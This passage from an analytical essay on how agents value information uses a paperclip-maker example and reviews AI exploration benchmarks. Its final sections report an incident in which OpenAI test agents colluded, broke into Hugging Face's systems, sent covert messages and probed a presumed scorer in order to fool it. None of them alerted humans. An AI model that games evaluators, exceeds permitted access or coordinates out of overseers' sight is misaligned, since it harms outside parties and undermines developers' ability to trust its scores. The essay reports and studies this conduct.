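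The method works well only if the sets are the right size. A set that is too narrow may leave out the truth, and one that is too wide may include a worst case so bad that all the agent's options look alike. The paperclip-maker could adopt the hypothesis that the hill contains *at least* enough iron for 10,000 paperclips, which would be true even under H4. This would keep it from expecting too much from the pit but would not lead it to dredge the stream.

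### Keeping options open

An agent that expects to think of something new has a reason to avoid actions it can't undo. Suppose the paperclip-maker can dump the pit's waste in the stream, which would bury the black sand for good, or carry it to the far side of the hill, which would use up steel for 2,000 paperclips. The stream is worthless under its three original hypotheses, so considering only those, it should dump the waste there. But the longer trip is worthwhile if there is more than about a 0.4% chance that leaving the stream clear will later bring in an extra 490,000 paperclips, as it could under H4.

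In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that the prospect of learning more gives a decision-maker another reason to delay an irreversible project, such as building a dam in a wild valley. But their decision-maker knows what it might learn, so their result is another application of the value of information, this time to when to act.

David Kreps came closer to the case of an agent that doesn't know. In 1979 he considered a person who chooses a menu now and a dish from it later. Suppose that she never prefers a menu to a longer one that includes it, and that if an extra dish adds nothing to a menu, it adds nothing to any longer version of that menu. Kreps proved that she then chooses as if she had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu by the best dish it offered for each taste.

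So a consistent preference for flexibility looks from the outside like an ordinary calculation, even if the person can't say what might change her mind. The theorem doesn't show that her preference is wise, since she could greatly overvalue long menus and still satisfy both conditions. The paperclip-maker can't keep every option open, because then it would never dig anywhere. It also can't use Kreps's theorem to decide that the stream deserves more protection than the rest of the hill.

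### Thinking of new hypotheses

An agent can also try to extend its hypothesis set directly. Some programs do this by combining simple mathematical pieces into new formulas and keeping those that fit the data. Others add a new category whenever an observation fits none of the existing ones. Both methods search a range that a programmer has defined, although it may be too large for anyone to list. Musslick and colleagues, whose program only adjusted the numbers in a fixed formula, describe finding the right form of model as the most challenging part of discovering a theory.

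An agent can use a failed check as a signal to start such a search, and it may be able to use the pattern of the errors to decide where to look. If the coin alternates, the agent that counts switches has almost found the right hypothesis. Similarly, the iron on the magnet points to the stream. But nobody has a general formula for how long an agent should spend looking for ideas, because the benefit depends on the ideas it would find.

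### Can an agent put a price on surprise?

An agent can use past experience to estimate roughly how likely surprises are in general. In 1953 I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations.

Suppose the paperclip-maker has dug 200 hills and recorded how the iron lay in each, and six of the arrangements occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next hill will have a new arrangement is 6/200, or 3%. If recognising a new arrangement has gained the machine 100,000 paperclips on average, and a general look round the site would reveal half of the new arrangements, the look is worth 0.03 × 0.5 × 100, or 1.5 in the table's units. The machine should look round if doing so uses less steel than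 1,500 paperclips would.

The machine can calculate this value without having thought of H4, but the result covers only looking around in general. To estimate the value of the magnet test, the machine would need a record of what it had found in streams. An agent can use its past experience in the same way to decide how often to check its model, run a random experiment or give something up to stay flexible. Without such a record, these methods are only rules of thumb. The pessimistic agent and the infra-Bayesian agent don't estimate the value of surprises, and rely on guarantees that hold only under their own assumptions.

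Good and Turing's estimate also assumes that the next hill comes from the same population as the earlier ones. After one hill, the estimated chance of something new is 100%, and it usually falls as the machine sees familiar arrangements again. If the machine then moves to a region with a different geology, the estimate will still be low when it arrives.

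## Do current AI systems gather evidence in this way?

The best current AI systems can work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves by experimenting on it, and in some games they need fewer actions than a typical person. It is harder to tell whether they experiment because it serves a goal, since a system that had simply learned to try things in new places would often behave the same way.

### Games without instructions

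In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games for testing AI systems. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the player gets no instructions or stated goal. It has to try actions and see what changes to work out the rules and how to win. People can solve every game.

At the release, the best score for any leading AI model was 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. These scores come from the *Standard harness* (a harness is the software that connects a model to the game), in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% for Astra on the *Provider Adapter harness*, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

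| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both columns show the same model, so much of the gap probably comes from what information it can retain. In the Standard harness, Astra has to choose what to write down before it is clear what will be needed, like the woman who could leave herself only a short note about the forecast. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, with settings that kept earlier reasoning and condensed long histories, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

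The 62.7% is therefore the right figure to compare with the scores from earlier in the year. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news stories, including one of its own, instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. But the 99.9% is better evidence of how well Astra can investigate when it doesn't lose track of what it has found.

Astra also investigates efficiently. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions taken by those who finished each level. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even when they eventually solved a game.

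In a separate test, Astra could also write and run its own programs. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, then a model of how the patrols moved. It used another program to compare its predictions with what it observed, a simple version of the check that Box recommended to statisticians.

### How much do the games show?

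The public games may be a poor test of exploration. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, reports that simple strategies can get through all 25. Ten need only a single blind step, and eight need only one action repeated up to 200 times. However, a random player scored zero on the same games in Liew's tests, so a program evidently can't score well just by acting at random. Astra's results come from a different set, which ARC Prize calls Semi-Private.

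The low scores in March may also have made AI systems look worse at experimenting than they were. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as text, with short strings of characters in place of coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five without being given the rules. The text versions are not exact copies, because some of the original puzzles depend on space in a way that text can't reproduce, but the result suggests that part of the difficulty was in reading the grids.

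ARC Prize says Astra's result isn't proof of general intelligence, because the games are far simpler than the real world. Each game has a definite end, and an action always has the same effect in the same situation. A player can therefore learn a rule from one well-chosen action, whereas the paperclip-maker could not be sure of anything after one reading from its unreliable depth test.

### Models that stopped exploring too early

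Earlier language models often explored badly even in much simpler tasks. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of small and medium-sized models from Google. In each task, a model had 50 turns to choose among buttons that gave randomly varying rewards with different averages. The researchers ran 64 of these tasks at a time.

With ten buttons, the smallest model tried four of them on average, and the two larger ones tried six or seven. When the models could not reason in writing before choosing, they tried only two or three. After about ten turns they mostly stopped trying new buttons and kept choosing the best one they had found. The smallest model also tended to copy whichever choice appeared most often in its record, even if that choice gave low rewards.

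In one experiment, the largest model often worked out which button to press but then pressed another. Researchers asked it to use a standard rule called UCB, which scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that is larger the less often the button has been tried. The player then presses the button with the highest score. The model identified the right button in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

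In the 20-button task, however, the two larger models did better than UCB over 50 turns, although they tried fewer than half the buttons. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the shortness of the game, which is a reasonable explanation. Ignoring some options isn't always a mistake in a short game, because a player that tries all 20 buttons has used 40% of its turns before it can benefit from what it learned.

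The researchers then trained models further with rewards from the game, which increased the share of buttons that the smallest model tried by 12%. Adding a bonus during training for trying each new button raised the share from 50% to 70%, and the models' results improved. When the researchers instead made the largest model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as UCB, so it could use the evidence but didn't gather it on its own.

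These results come from models much weaker than Astra, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The effect of the bonus still matters because it shows that rewarding exploration directly during training can make a model explore more.

### Designing experiments in simulated science

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on tasks closer to scientific research, using ten simulated settings built from real scientific models. In one, the AI chooses the ages at which to measure a dugong, a large sea mammal, to learn how dugongs grow. In another, it chooses where to take readings to find hidden sources of a signal. After up to ten experiments, the AI makes predictions and writes an explanation. A second AI then tries to make predictions from the explanation alone.

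The researchers scored each experiment by how many bits of information it was expected to provide about the unknown quantities. None of the six models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well at either choosing experiments or finding a good theory. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Letting a model write and fit its own statistical programs didn't reliably help.

This score can favour a test that is informative but useless for the decision, like the one for the origin of the ore. Gandhi and colleagues partly avoid the problem by giving the AI a goal in each setting and also scoring its predictions for that goal. They count the bits using the true model of the setting, which the AI doesn't have. A low score can therefore mean either that the AI chose badly among the hypotheses it had or that it never thought of the right one.

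*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a system that combines a language model with a Bayesian method for choosing experiments. Its designers tested it on seven of the BoxingGym settings, starting each run with a few experiments chosen at random. A system like this could make up for a language model's poor choices among known hypotheses, but something would still have to propose the hypotheses.

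### What the agents wanted to know about their test

In games and simulations like these, researchers give the AI a task that it can do only by investigating. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This incident is better evidence about motives, because nobody had asked the agents to investigate.

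The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

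OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. Each had to retrieve a secret code from a program by exploiting one particular flaw. By mistake, many of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw didn't give access to the code. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Within hours they had worked out another way to get the codes.

The agents didn't simply submit these codes, because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any code obtained in the wrong way. So they tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to find clues there. METR judged that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer and were less interested in stealing answers.

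To study their motives, the investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
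| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The classification suggested that about 60 agents acted mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or other agents' records. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. It had to leave much of its analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes and sometimes described the agents' actions too charitably. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of Sol, and the rest were copies of an internal research model that METR could not question. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions.

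OpenAI had no scorer that read transcripts. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the codes they already had. A paper about the test had given them the idea that such a scorer existed, and much of their research depended on that idea.

### Experiments on the scorer

Some of what the agents did fits the definition of an experiment closely. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could never see how the scorer treated that answer. One agent realised that an agent about to finish could leave behind a small program that would send the others a message about the scoring process. After many failed attempts, one of these messages revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

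The agent that thought of this also planned a riskier version that would test a way of cheating in its own final submission. It then estimated that the plan could help in fewer than 5% of cases and might make it fail in more than 20%. It deleted its program minutes before submitting. This is a rough version of the paperclip-maker's calculation of whether a test is worth the steel it would use.

In another project, agents tried to learn why their computers sometimes reset themselves. An early hypothesis was that the computers had run out of memory, but most agents abandoned it when others reported resets with plenty of memory free. Some then predicted the next wave of resets from very little data and were wrong. Eventually one agent built a logging system that would distinguish between several remaining explanations, much as in the second line of Arbital's list.

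### Reasoning or habit?

These examples support the view that the agents were reasoning about means to an end. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. An agent with an ordinary task could succeed without knowing how the scorer worked, so that knowledge would have been much less useful to it. One of the main coordinators also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the search found no link to the test, although METR notes that it may have run out of budget around then.

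Other behaviour is harder to explain in this way. METR found that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them, and joined it in the general hope of finding something interesting. This could still be sensible, as general exploration can be for the paperclip-maker, but few of the agents seem to have considered whether it was worth the effort.

Many also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. If an agent wants only to pass its own task, evidence that arrives after it has stopped is useless to it. Some agents reasoned that they had already spoiled their chances and so had little to lose, while others described their actions as altruistic. Either their goals included the success of other agents, or they had a habit of cooperating. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to work together in certain cases, which might explain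 some of this behavior.

Training may also have encouraged the behaviour more directly, by rewarding systems that happened to discover how a test worked. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, but METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

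The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in January 2026 that claims about convergence in real systems must be supported by facts about how those systems think. The theorems on the value of information describe agents that compare the expected results of their actions. They don't establish whether a trained model does this, and its behaviour in one incident can't either.

The agents' written reasoning is evidence about how they think, but it isn't conclusive. Gemma often worked out the right button and then pressed another, so a model's stated calculation doesn't always control what it does. The agents in the incident were far more capable, and their actions usually matched their plans. Even so, a model could act from habit and write down a plausible reason.

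Differences between models suggest that capability alone doesn't determine how far they will go. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, informed by the incident, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted attack target 48% of the time. Astra never did, although it is the stronger model. This is OpenAI's own result on a single test, and it doesn't show that Astra would stay within its limits elsewhere. It also doesn't show that Astra is less inclined to seek evidence, since a model can seek evidence and still respect limits on how it does so.

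A more direct test would give the same agents the same tasks but truthfully tell them how OpenAI would score their work. Agents that had been investigating the scorer as a means to a high score should then mostly stop, like the woman with the umbrella once she has heard the forecast. If they carried on, habit or curiosity would be the better explanation. Stopping would be weaker evidence that they investigated for the sake of the score, because a habit can also depend on the situation. Outsiders can't run this test on the main model from the incident because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted access to it.

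The most plausible explanation at present combines training and reasoning. Training probably gave the agents a strong tendency to pursue high scores and to work together. In acting on that tendency, at least some of them reasoned about which facts they needed and how to get them. The evidence doesn't show how much of the investigation is due to each.

### How looking for evidence can harm others

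An agent can do serious damage while only gathering information, because the value it places on information depends only on what it cares about. If a depth test on the paperclip-maker's hill would also crack a neighbour's well, that damage wouldn't change the test's value to the machine unless its goal gave some weight to the neighbour.

Other people also often hold the useful evidence. The agents looked for facts about a test by getting into private databases and code belonging to Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with the test. One agent found that its access also let it restart or delete the company's working machines. It did neither because it thought the ethical risk was too great, but it kept using its stolen access to investigate.

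Experiments can also interfere with systems that other people rely on. A week before the attack, a server that supplied software inside OpenAI stopped working because agents sent it too many requests.

Some facts are harmful for an agent to learn because people need it not to know them. In the haulage game, the paperclip-maker's knowledge of the ore spoiled an arrangement that had suited both sides. Similarly, if an agent learns enough about the scorer of an ability test to fool it, the developer can no longer judge the agent's ability from a high score, and may trust it with work it can't do safely.

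The agents often recognised that they had no permission for the attack. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", one of them wrote. METR found a few cases where ethical doubts changed what an agent did. One agent stayed out of the attack because it considered the attack malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.
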